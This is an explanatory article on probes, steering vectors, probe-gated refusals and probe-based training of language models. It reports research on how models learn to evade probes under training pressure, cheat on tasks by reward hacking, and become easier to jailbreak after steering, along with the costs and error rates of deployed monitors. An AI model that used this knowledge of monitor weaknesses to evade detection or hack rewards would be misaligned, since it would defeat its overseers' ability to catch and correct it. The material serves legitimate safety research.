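# Inference-time steering versus training with interpretability signals

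## What are activations, probes and steering vectors?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside the network between input and output. Some of their methods produce a signal, which is a number that indicates, while the model is running, whether a text has some property such as toxicity or deception. Developers can use this signal at inference time, when a finished model is answering users, to change or block an answer. They can also use it in training, to help decide how the model should change. Only training changes the model itself, and most of the disagreement over the two practices is about the consequences of that difference.

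### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. Once training ends, they stay the same for every user and prompt. Activations are the intermediate results the model computes as it processes a particular text, so they change with each input. They are lost unless someone records them.

Most current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass it through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the standard account of how these layers pass information to one another. Each layer reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total is called the residual stream. It carries the outputs of earlier layers to later ones without doing any processing itself, and information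 stays in it until some layer removes it. Below, h is this vector at one layer and one token position. It may have hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

Single entries of h have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole stream, along with the matrices that read and write it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions. *The Story So Far*, an essay in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the idea with a network of three neurons. Averaging its activations over many texts about cats might give (0.8, 0, 0.35), and the line from zero to that point is a candidate "cat direction". With thousands of dimensions, one activation can point partly along many such directions at once.

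### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes h and returns a probability p that the property is present:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of numbers as long as h, and w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The constant b shifts the total, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Geometrically, w is a direction, and w·h grows as the activation extends further along it. If w = (2, 0, 2) and b = −1.5, the cat activation above gives w·h + b = 0.8 and p ≈ 0.69, while an activation of (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) from another text gives −0.9 and p ≈ 0.29.

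The values of w and b come from labelled examples. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, gave toxic online comments to Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, and collected its replies. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each reply and used a separate text classifier to label the reply as toxic or not. They then found w and b from 500 such replies using logistic regression, the usual way to fit a formula of this shape. They fitted a probe at each of the model's 34 layers, without changing the model's own weights, and kept the one at layer 20, which separated the two classes best.

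The usual measure of a probe's performance is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. To act on a score, a developer also has to choose a threshold above which it counts as a detection, and AUC does not depend on that choice.

Probes are attractive mainly because they need little extra computation. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds only its own small calculation, whereas monitoring every conversation with a second model of similar ability could double the cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that its best probes for cyber-attack requests did about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since deployed such probes in public versions of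 Gemini.

### Steering vectors

Steering changes h, whereas a probe only measures it. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes steering as a third way to control a model, alongside rewriting its input and updating its weights. The simplest form of steering replaces h with h + αv at a chosen layer while the model generates text. The steering vector v is a direction, and α sets the strength. Every later layer computes from the altered value.

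To find v, researchers commonly record the model's activations on examples associated with the desired behaviour and on examples that are not, then subtract one average from the other. Which activations they record matters a good deal. Ye and colleagues kept the intervention fixed and varied only this choice, across three models and a range of tasks, from mentioning a given object to refusing requests. Vectors from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour succeeded 48% of the time on average at the best settings, compared with 20% for vectors averaged over answers that already displayed the behaviour. A property can therefore be easy to read from activations that are of little use for producing it, so a good probe direction need not be a good steering direction.

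If a developer adds the scaled steering vector αv at the layer that a probe reads, the probe's w·h + b changes by α(w·v). In the toy example, v = (1, 0, 0) with α = −0.5 lowers the cat score from 0.69 to 0.45 without changing any weights. Only an experiment can show whether the text also becomes less about cats.

### How training updates the weights

Training starts from a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly by some standard. The training program works out how the loss would change with each weight (the gradient) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After a model has learned to predict text, developers adapt it further in a stage called post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) sorts post-training methods into three kinds.

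Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers. For a prompt x and an example answer y, the loss is −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability the model gives y, so each update makes the examples more likely. The model's own answers are used only if developers include them among the examples.

Preference optimisation uses comparisons between a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. Developers can train a separate reward model to predict which answer will be judged better, then optimise the language model for high scores from that reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, and measures both changes against a frozen copy of the starting model.

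In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer may be a reward model, or a program that checks a sum or runs a unit test.

Pushed too far, optimisation for a score can wreck a model; the symptoms that Lambert lists include repeated text and sudden switches of language. The common safeguard is a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the one it started from. With reward r and penalty strength β, training maximises the average of r minus β times the KL divergence, defined as

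KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

with the sum running over possible answers. If the reference gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the new model gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is about 0.51; if the two models agree, it is zero. Lambert derives the best possible policy under this objective, which is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r/β). One extra point of reward thus multiplies an answer's relative odds by about 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. An answer that the reference model would never give stays at zero however large its reward. The penalty compares only the probabilities of answers, so it puts no direct limit on how far the activations behind them may move.

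### What a runtime intervention leaves unchanged

A runtime intervention is any use of an internal signal that alters or blocks an output without updating the weights. Examples include steering and a probe that triggers a refusal. Neither involves a gradient, and the next user's prompt goes to the same model. The altered text stays in the model's context and can affect what it writes later in the conversation, but this effect ends when the conversation does.

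The model cannot learn from a runtime intervention unless the results later reach training or selection. For instance, steered answers might become training examples, or developers might use the probe's flags to filter logs for training. A developer who trains ten candidate models and releases the one the probe flags least often is selecting partly for low probe scores, even though no gradient is involved. A low score can come from good behaviour or from bad behaviour that the probe misses.

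### Evasion incentives

An evasion incentive exists when a training or selection process favours keeping an unwanted behaviour undetected over dropping it. Suppose cheating on a task earns the model an extra reward g, and the developer subtracts a penalty c whenever a detector fires. Honest work then earns 0, detected cheating earns g − c, and undetected cheating earns g. If c is larger than g, training discourages detected cheating, but undetected cheating still earns the most. If cheating brings no extra reward (g = 0), honest work and undetected cheating both earn 0, so the incentive disappears. *The Story So Far* makes the same argument about penalising concepts. If a concept helps with the task, the penalty conflicts with the reward for doing the task well.

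The term describes the process, whatever its outcome. The model may drop the behaviour because it is more likely to find honest work by chance, or it may never produce a case that the detector misses and training can reinforce. A failing detector also doesn't show that such an incentive was involved, since detectors fail for at least two other reasons.

Some probes are inaccurate from the start. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested a recipe for deception probes from earlier research on Gemma 2 9B. On one set of questions, where the model comes under pressure to lie about facts it knows, the probe's AUC was 0.374, which is worse than chance, even though nobody had trained the model against the probe. The recipe contrasts honest and deceptive instructions, and probes of this type also fire on fiction and harmless role-play. The activations did contain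 the information needed to detect deception, since a probe trained on examples from the same test set reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The problem was that the probe transferred poorly from one setting to another. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) traces this problem in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to the directions in the activations that the probe uses. When the probe could use only 8 to 15 well-chosen directions, training on role-play scenarios worked nearly as well as training on the new setting itself. But the search for those directions needed labelled examples from the new setting, which a developer facing an unfamiliar kind of deception does not have.

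The other cause is drift, since any further training can move activations, even training unrelated to the probe. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes for four properties and tested them after routine updates to two small models. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, lowered a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning with small added weight matrices did so in 43%. Probes for private information degraded most and those related to refusal least. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, which suggests that the information had moved rather than vanished. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. Mapping the new activations back to the old ones with a linear map plus a constant shift restored the probes in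 all nine cases tested, without any labels.

Drift can also make a probe unreliable in use while barely changing its AUC. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds so that probes would flag 1% of harmless prompts, then swapped in updated versions of the models. In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although no probe's AUC changed by more than 0.0058. The scores had shifted together, so harmful prompts still ranked above harmless ones, but many more harmless prompts exceeded the threshold.

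A drop in accuracy after training is therefore weak evidence of evasion. Successfully retraining the probe shows that the information survived, but not why it moved. A better test is to compare against a run that uses the same kind of training without a probe. Wehner and Fritz included such a run, in which a text classifier chose the preferred answers for DPO. The AUC of held-out probes, kept out of training as an independent check, still dropped to 0.866. They ran each condition only once, so the exact figure is not very reliable, but the result shows that probe AUC can fall even when training doesn't reward the model for evading a probe.

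### Origin of "the most forbidden technique"

The best-known warning about evasion incentives comes from research on the intermediate steps, or chain of thought, that reasoning models write before they answer. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025) reported that a second model, acting as a monitor, could catch cheating on coding tasks by reading these steps. When the researchers penalised chains of thought that revealed cheating, the reasoning model cheated less often, but the monitor missed almost all the cheating that remained. OpenAI advised developers against applying strong pressure of this kind.

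Days later, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, turned the advice into a general rule that developers should train on a model's output, but never on the method that produced it or the technique used to inspect that method. He quotes a warning Eliezer Yudkowsky gave three years earlier, that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned ones that are harder to detect. He also extends the rule to indirect routes, with a fable in which Frog shields the chain of thought from gradients and Toad answers, "But there is still selection pressure." OpenAI's researchers had raised the possibility that fixing the flaws their monitor exposed could create similar pressure, though they had found no evidence of it.

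Mowshowitz's wording already covered interpretability in general, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a reason to apply it to probes. Ordinary reinforcement learning shapes the chain of thought and the activations only through their contribution to a rewarded answer. Either may therefore still contain information, such as an intent to misbehave, that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, and penalizing either directly could remove that advantage. This is an argument by analogy, since OpenAI's experiment involved no probes. Wehner and Fritz nonetheless cite the slogan as a warning about their own probe-based training, and *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* disputes what it describes as a common belief that the slogan rules out any use of interpretability in training.

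## How do steering and probe-gated refusals act while a model runs?

Steering changes an activation partway through the model's computation, which changes the text the model produces. Probe-gated refusal leaves the computation unchanged, and software outside the model uses the probe's score to release or withhold the answer.

### Building a steering vector

A steering vector is usually computed by subtracting one average activation from another, a method called difference of means. Bas and Novak (2025) used it in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including talking like a pirate and flattering the user. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that called for it and five that called for opposite or neutral behaviour. They combined each prompt with 20 questions, giving 200 examples per behaviour, and read the activations at layer 15.

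Subtraction cancels what the two sets share, such as the topics of the questions, but leaves accidental differences in place. If the prompts for the behaviour happen to be longer, v will partly encode length.

Ye and colleagues found that activations from prompts steer better than activations from finished answers, then looked for where best to read them. The prompts that worked best for making a model mention dogs contained an instruction, some worked examples and then an unfinished reply, "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". They took the activation at the last word, just before "dog" would appear. Subtracting the activation for the same unfinished reply without the material about dogs made the vector cleaner by removing what came from the unfinished sentence itself.

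### Adding and removing a direction

Suppose an activation has only two entries, h = (2, 1), and the direction is r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The projection h·r = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 measures how far the activation extends along r.

Adding 3r gives (2, 1) + (1.8, 2.4) = (3.8, 3.4), and the projection rises to 5. The projection of any other activation would also rise by 3. Removal uses the formula h − (h·r)r, which here gives (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is 0. The amount removed depends on the activation, so one with no component along r is unchanged.

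Removing r can also stop a probe at the same layer from distinguishing between texts. If the probe's weights w are parallel to r, then w·h is 0 for every text after removal, and the probe always returns sigmoid(b). To steer and monitor along the same direction, a developer has to read the probe's score before changing the activation.

Neither operation changes the part of h perpendicular to r. Side effects arise because r may carry more than one property. One way to protect a second property is to subtract from r its component along that property's direction. If the protected direction is c = (1, 0), the subtraction leaves (0, 0.8), which points along (0, 1). Removing that direction from h gives (2, 0), whose projection on c is still 2.

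The developer also chooses which tokens to steer. Ye and colleagues changed activations only while the model was generating its answer, not while it was processing the prompt.

### How reliable and specific is steering?

The steering strength α is hard to choose. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20 and had GPT-4.1 grade the answers. As strength increased, the target trait peaked at low or moderate values and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Across all trials, relevance averaged 44.0 out of 100 and coherence 49.3, compared with about 80 and about 88 when the researchers asked for the behaviour in the prompt instead. These averages probably include many settings that no developer would use, so they overstate how much well-chosen steering harms the answers.

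How well steering worked also depended on the kind of behaviour. Steering scored 90.8 on personality traits, compared with 87.9 for prompting the same model, but 51.4 on imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, where prompting scored 89.1. A vector seems able to strengthen a tendency the model already has, but it can't supply the facts that a convincing imitation needs. Bas and Novak also couldn't tell in advance which vectors would work. The size of the difference between the positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with success (−0.045 across the 50 behaviours).

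In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) fixed one layer and strength for each method, because a developer can't retune a vector for every prompt. They measured the average probability that the model gave to the target answer on two-option questions. The control test required steering to raise this probability by at least 0.15, to at least 0.70, with further limits on accuracy and variability. The utility test limited the fall in general benchmark scores to two percentage points. The robustness test required steering to keep 80% of the probability after changes to the prompt, such as assigning the model a role or encoding the question in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols.

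For refusal, Ding and colleagues report all three tests on four models, each with two kinds of vector. None of the eight combinations passed the control test, though some came close. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, a difference-of-means vector raised the probability from 0.65 to 0.77, a gain of 0.12 when the test required 0.15. All four difference-of-means vectors passed the utility test, while all four vectors derived from a linear probe failed it. This fits the earlier point that a direction good for reading a property can be poor for producing it.

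Only one combination passed the robustness test, a difference-of-means vector in Google's Gemma-7B. Its probability fell from 0.58 to 0.48 under Base64, so it kept 83% of its original value, while Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 0.77 to 0.51 and failed. Gemma's pass means little, because both models ended up near the 0.5 expected from guessing and Gemma had started closer to it. Models of this size may be unable to read Base64, in which case the test is weak evidence about steering. Role prompts weakened the effect less and sometimes strengthened it, as in Llama-2-13B-Chat, where the probability of refusal rose from 0.75 to 0.86.

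The most worrying side effect so far concerns safety. Models trained to refuse dangerous requests also turn down harmless ones that sound alarming, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered four models of up to 8 billion parameters to reduce this over-refusal. They compared five methods and included examples meant to preserve refusals of truly harmful requests. Besides ordinary harmful requests, they tested the same requests behind a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were:

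| Measure | No steering | Difference of means | Removal with refusal protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmless but alarming requests | 84% | 92% | 93% |
| Safety score on harmful requests | 97% | 93% | 94% |
| Safety score on harmful requests behind a jailbreak | 55% | 27% | 30% |

The last column uses the protective subtraction worked through above to protect refusal of harmful requests. Refusal stayed almost the same on ordinary harmful requests but fell 25 points on jailbreaks. All 20 combinations of model and method became easier to jailbreak, by 5 to 30 points, although most kept their scores on general benchmarks. A developer who checked only ordinary harmful requests and benchmarks would have missed the problem.

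Goyal and Daumé trace the weakened safety to the model's activations. In Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, the activations for harmful requests that use a jailbreak lie close to those for harmless requests, so a vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests acts on both. Steering models to base their answers on supplied documents also made them more easily misled by irrelevant text. Both experiments steered models towards accepting a request or a document, so they don't show that steering towards refusal would weaken safety in the same way.

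### Conditional steering

Many of these drawbacks come from steering when nothing is wrong. Conditional steering measures the activation first to decide whether to steer. In the simplest version, the developer sets a threshold on the projection, say 1.5. An activation of (2, 1) has projection 2, so the system adds the vector. An activation of (1, 0.5) has projection 1, so the system leaves it unchanged. The direction measured can differ from the direction added, so a high toxicity measurement could trigger a politeness vector.

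Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace the yes-or-no decision with a gate g between 0 and 1 for every token:

new h = (1 − g)·h + g·T(h)

Here T(h) is the activation after full steering. If T adds 3r, a gate of 0.5 turns (2, 1) into (2.9, 2.2), raising its projection from 2 to 3.5. A gate of 0.02 raises it only to 2.06. The gate has the same formula as a linear probe. The researchers fit it by contrasting texts that show the unwanted behaviour with texts that steering should not change. They use each text's average activation for fitting, because nobody has labelled which words make a sentence toxic, and then apply the gate to single tokens.

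Each steered layer has one such gate. If an early layer has already moved an activation away from toxicity, later gates tend to give lower values and steer less. Computing a gate value takes very little compute compared with running the layer itself. In toxicity tests, the method balanced low toxicity with fluency better than steering everywhere did, and it also outperformed three earlier conditional methods. It still depends on the gate detecting the problem, so a harmful request whose activations resemble those of a harmless one could produce a low gate value and receive little steering.

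Conditional steering has come close to wide use at least once. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a hidden safeguard meant to make it less useful for building rival frontier models. The original documentation, quoted in Willison (2026), listed steering vectors as one possible method, along with rewritten prompts and small sets of additional trained weights. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and users would not have known when it was active. Researchers objected strongly. Two days after the release, Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) described a visible switch to another model in place of the hidden safeguard.

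### Probe-gated refusal

A probe-gated refusal starts from the same measurement but never changes an activation. As the model processes the text, the probe turns each token's activation into a score. The software combines the scores and compares the result with a threshold. If the result is above the threshold, the system can refuse, stop an answer already under way, or escalate the exchange to a slower, more accurate classifier. Otherwise, the conversation continues. Scores also have other runtime uses, such as picking the best of several sampled answers.

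The way the software combines token scores greatly affects how well it detects attacks. A plain average fails on long prompts. If 100 tokens of an attack score +5 each and 999,900 tokens of ordinary code score −1 each, the average is −0.9994, almost the same as for the code alone. If the software uses the highest score instead, a single stray token can cause a false alarm.

A running average can keep a single high score from triggering the alarm while still responding to several in a row. Suppose the newest score and the previous average have equal weight, the average starts at 0, and the threshold is 2.5. Scores of 0, 4 and 0 produce averages of 0, 2 and 1, which stay below the threshold. Scores of 4, 4 and 4 produce averages of 2, 3 and 3.5, so the alarm goes off at the second token. The software has to store only the current average between tokens.

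A probe that scores an answer as the model generates it also needs special training. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, had labels only for whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange can open with harmless sentences. Ordinary training would teach the probe to rate those openings as harmful. The researchers therefore used a loss function that gives most weight to the highest-scoring tokens, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless without penalty. The loss function also heavily penalizes confident false alarms, which suits a system where one flag blocks the rest of the answer.

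Kramár and colleagues measured how these choices affect the error rates of their cyber-attack probes for Gemini. Their preferred probe takes a weighted average of the token scores in each ten-token window and keeps the highest average. The table compares it with a linear probe that averages over the whole prompt and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the prompt directly.

| Error | Preferred probe | Whole-prompt average | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
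|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 1.05% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 6.71% | 11.41% | 14.09% |
| False alarms, very long ordinary prompts | 1.23% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 8.58% | 13.69% | 8.58% |
| Missed attacks, very long prompts | 3.03% | 99.13% | 6.06% |
| Missed attacks, several turns | 26.25% | 63.32% | 13.51% |

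Even the preferred probe would work poorly if it alone decided which prompts to refuse, because most of the prompts it flagged would be harmless. Suppose one in 10,000 prompts is an attack. Among a million short prompts, the probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks, but its 0.7% false-alarm rate would also flag about 7,000 harmless prompts.

In a cascade, the probe handles easy cases and a more expensive classifier examines the rest. Kramár and colleagues' system clears prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends those in between to a language model. With about 8% of prompts going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt. The error bars are wide, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

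### Probes in deployed safeguards

Anthropic's first system of this general kind, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate language models rather than probes to check prompts and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude conversations. Later that year, Anthropic reported that a monitor built on the model's own activations, which needed about as much compute as one extra layer, could slightly outperform a separate classifier that added about 25%.

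The 2026 system from Cunningham and colleagues puts a linear probe in front. It scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes suspicious ones to a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the two, using their values before the sigmoid:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier −3, the result is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, so a confident classifier can outweigh a moderate alarm from the probe. The probe's scores agreed less with those of the language-model classifiers than the classifiers' scores agreed with each other. This helps explain why combining the probe with a classifier caught more attacks than combining two classifiers.

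In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in a shadow deployment, where it scored real traffic without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic for a second check, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of queries. That figure includes any correct refusals, so the false-alarm rate was at most 0.05%. Anthropic estimates that the system requires about 1% more computation.

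The probe helped most by reducing computation. An earlier cascade, which used a small language model instead of the probe, refused even fewer queries (0.036%) but needed eight times as much computation. People paid to attack the new system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. The earlier cascade had five in 569,000, but one success is too little data to show that the new system is safer.

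In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was also deploying probes to flag possible misuse of Claude for cyber attacks in real time, and was expanding its ability to block malicious traffic. Google's deployed probes also look for cyber attacks, but Kramár and colleagues describe the response to a flag only as "a misuse mitigation". Their published tests cover only prompts, not the model's answers.

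More is public about what happens after a detector fires on Anthropic's Fable models, though these detectors may not be probes. Anthropic describes the ones for biology as smaller AI systems. When a detector fires, a more limited model usually answers in Fable's place, and the user can see the switch. According to Anthropic's help page, some requests get no answer, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning. According to an earlier version of that page, users who had turned off automatic switching had their conversation paused and could edit the message and try again. Developers using the API receive a refusal code that their software can read.

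These switches occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to early Anthropic figures reported by the technology site Tech Jack Solutions in June 2026. That could be far more than the 0.05% of queries in the weapons trial, though a session can contain many queries. The Fable safeguards also cover much broader subjects, where legitimate work is common. Anthropic accepted more false alarms in biology because misuse there could be catastrophic.

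### What each mechanism leaves behind

Each mechanism leaves material that later training could use.

| Mechanism | What remains in the conversation | What the developer can record |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Altered text, with no visible sign of the change | The vector, layer and strength |
| Conditional steering | A mixture of altered and ordinary text | The gate's value at each token |
| Refusal or stop | A refusal, sometimes after part of an answer | The prompt, the scores and any withheld text |
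| Escalation | An ordinary answer, a refusal or another model's answer | Both scores and the final decision |

Steered text in a log looks like anything else the model wrote unless someone records the intervention. Answers from a substitute model can be similarly hard to identify, because they appear in a conversation that began with a different model.

Refusal records are also incomplete because a harmful answer that the probe missed is logged as a normal, successful exchange. In a cascade like Anthropic's, about 94.5% of traffic never reaches the second classifier, so the probe's score is the only judgement available for most exchanges. When a user edits a blocked message and the new version gets through, the log holds two similar prompts with opposite outcomes. The user may have clarified a harmless request or found wording that the detector doesn't recognise, and a later training run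 can't distinguish these cases from the scores alone.

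## How can a probe's output change the weights?

A probe's score changes the weights only when a training run uses it. Developers can add the score to the loss as a penalty, subtract it from a reward, rank pairs of answers by it, or filter training data with it. A penalty in the loss applies direct pressure, because the gradient passes through the probe into the activations it reads. The other three methods usually apply indirect pressure, because the score only affects which outputs training rewards, prefers or keeps.

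### A penalty in the loss

Wehner and Fritz add the probe's output to the ordinary loss for predicting text:

L = L_LM + λp(h)

Here L_LM is the ordinary loss, p(h) is the probe's estimate that the text is toxic, and λ sets how much that estimate counts. The probe's w and b stay fixed, so training can lower p(h) only by changing the model.

The chain rule gives the strength and direction of the push. The probe computes z = w·h + b and then p = sigmoid(z). The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), and z changes with h at the rate w, so

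∂(λp)/∂h = λp(1 − p)w

Training moves against the gradient, so the penalty pushes h along −w, the direction in which the probe's score falls fastest. The toy probe from earlier, with w = (2, 0, 2) and b = −1.5, gave the cat activation (0.8, 0, 0.35) a p of 0.69. With λ = 1, the gradient is 0.69 × 0.31 × (2, 0, 2) ≈ (0.43, 0, 0.43). A step half that size against the gradient moves the activation to about (0.59, 0, 0.14) and lowers p to 0.49, although the text about cats hasn't changed.

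The training program can change h only by changing the weights of the layers below the probe. It continues the chain rule into those weights, and updating them also changes the activations for other texts. Steering with v = −w would push h in the same direction, but only while the developer applies it, whereas the penalty builds the shift into the weights. The penalty's formula doesn't include the text the model goes on to write, so a falling penalty is weak evidence of better behaviour. In some experiments, models learned to evade the probe that supplied their training signal.

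The factor p(1 − p) also makes the push uneven. It peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and drops to about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the penalty acts least on the texts the probe rates most clearly toxic. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) avoids this with a hinge loss, max(0, 1 + z). Its gradient is w for every token with z above −1 and zero for those below, so a token scoring 5 gets the same push as one scoring 0.

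That paper used only the hinge loss to change behaviour, with a KL term to preserve general ability. The models were Mistral 7B Instruct, which had little safety training, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct without its usual refusals. When the probe stayed fixed, the loss fell to zero, but harmfulness, scored from 0 to 1 by an automatic grader, stayed above 0.40. Refitting the probe after every update worked much better. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the same method in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* and measured a fall in harmfulness from 0.70 to 0.16 in Mistral and from 0.71 to 0.19 in Llama.

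A penalty of this kind discourages unwanted behavior but provides no example of a good answer. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses to harmful prompts at the selected checkpoints. Asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the trained Llama model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Much of the other output was broken text, especially from Mistral. Training against dishonesty probes caused fewer problems. In Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, the honesty score under pressure to lie rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of them, and the answers stayed coherent. After training, new linear probes could still detect harmfulness with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90 and dishonesty with AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, close to the values before training.

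### A reward in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model samples an answer y, and the developer can subtract λp from whatever reward the answer earns. Write r(y) for the result. Training tries to raise the average reward

J = Σ π(y|x) r(y)

where the sum runs over possible answers. If r(y) is a fixed number for each answer, only π depends on the weights, so ∇J = Σ r(y)∇π(y|x). Since ∇π = π∇log π, this becomes

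∇J = Σ π(y|x) r(y) ∇log π(y|x) = E[r(y) ∇log π(y|x)]

This is the score-function identity, where "score" is a statistical term unrelated to the probe's score. It lets the training program estimate the gradient by sampling answers and averaging. The probe contributes only a number that multiplies ∇log π. No gradient passes through the probe, so a lookup table with the same numbers would produce the same update.

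The derivation assumes that r(y) is fixed. If the probe reads the model being trained, its scores depend on the weights, and the product rule adds a second term, E[∇r(y)]. For r = −λp, this term sends the push −λp(1 − p)w back into the weights, as the penalty in the loss does. Fel and colleagues write out both terms and point out that "detaching" the score, which makes the software treat it as a constant, removes the second. Without detaching, the score can therefore put direct pressure on the weights as well as indirect pressure.

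Indirect pressure still favours outputs that the probe misses. Suppose a model has three possible replies to a rude comment. It gives a polite reply 50% of the time, a toxic reply that the probe detects 40% of the time, and a toxic reply that the probe misses 10% of the time. The probe scores the detected reply 0.9 and the other two 0.1. If the reward is −p, where p is the probe's score, the average reward is −0.42. Training programs often subtract this average from each reward, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged because ∇log π averages to zero. The polite reply and the missed toxic reply then each get +0.32, while the detected toxic reply gets −0.48. Training therefore reinforces each sample of the missed reply as strongly as each sample of the polite one.

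Activations can shift as a side effect of training because the weights that determine π(y|x) also compute h. Raising the probability of one answer changes weights throughout the network, including those in the layers before the probe. A KL penalty constrains only the probabilities of answers, so h can move, although the training does not specifically push it along −w. The model also starts to write different texts, which have different activations.

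Fel and colleagues compared the two routes by using the same harmfulness probe for both on the Mistral and Llama models. The original probe's AUC started at 0.87. It fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 after 50 updates with gradients passing through the probe (direct pressure), but only to between 0.84 and 0.86 when the probe served as a reward instead. Adding the direct term to a run with only indirect pressure lowered the final AUC from 0.82 to 0.67 in Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama. Each result comes from one run. New linear probes recovered an AUC of 0.84 to 0.86 after direct pressure, so the information about harmfulness was still present.

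A second experiment, with three runs per condition, produced similar results. Qwen3.5-9B had to combine numbers to reach a target and could cheat by opening a forbidden file. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised cheating from about 15% of attempts to 100%. Subtracting a probe's score from the reward nearly eliminated cheating, whether or not gradients passed through the probe. The probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on cheating and on permitted actions) fell from 0.98 to 0.57 with those gradients and stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 without them.

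A probe can still work after the activations move. Fel and colleagues tracked the direction from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one. Direct pressure rotated it by up to 62° in Mistral. A reward read from a frozen copy of the starting model, as in *Features as Rewards* (2026), also rotated it by about 50°, but the original probe kept an AUC of 0.84. If the direction starts at (1, 0), a 50° rotation takes it to about (0.64, 0.77). A probe with w = (1, 0) retains 64% of the original separation, which may be enough to rank most cases correctly.

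Indirect pressure sometimes changes activations more than this. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that, on coding tasks, reward penalties based on a probe's output shifted the activations the probe read, while screening out flagged outputs did not.

### Preference pairs ranked by a probe

A probe can also supply the comparisons for DPO. The developer samples several answers to each prompt, scores them, and pairs the lowest-scoring answer, y⁺, with the highest-scoring one, y⁻. The DPO loss for the pair is −log sigmoid(m), where

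m = β{log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)]}

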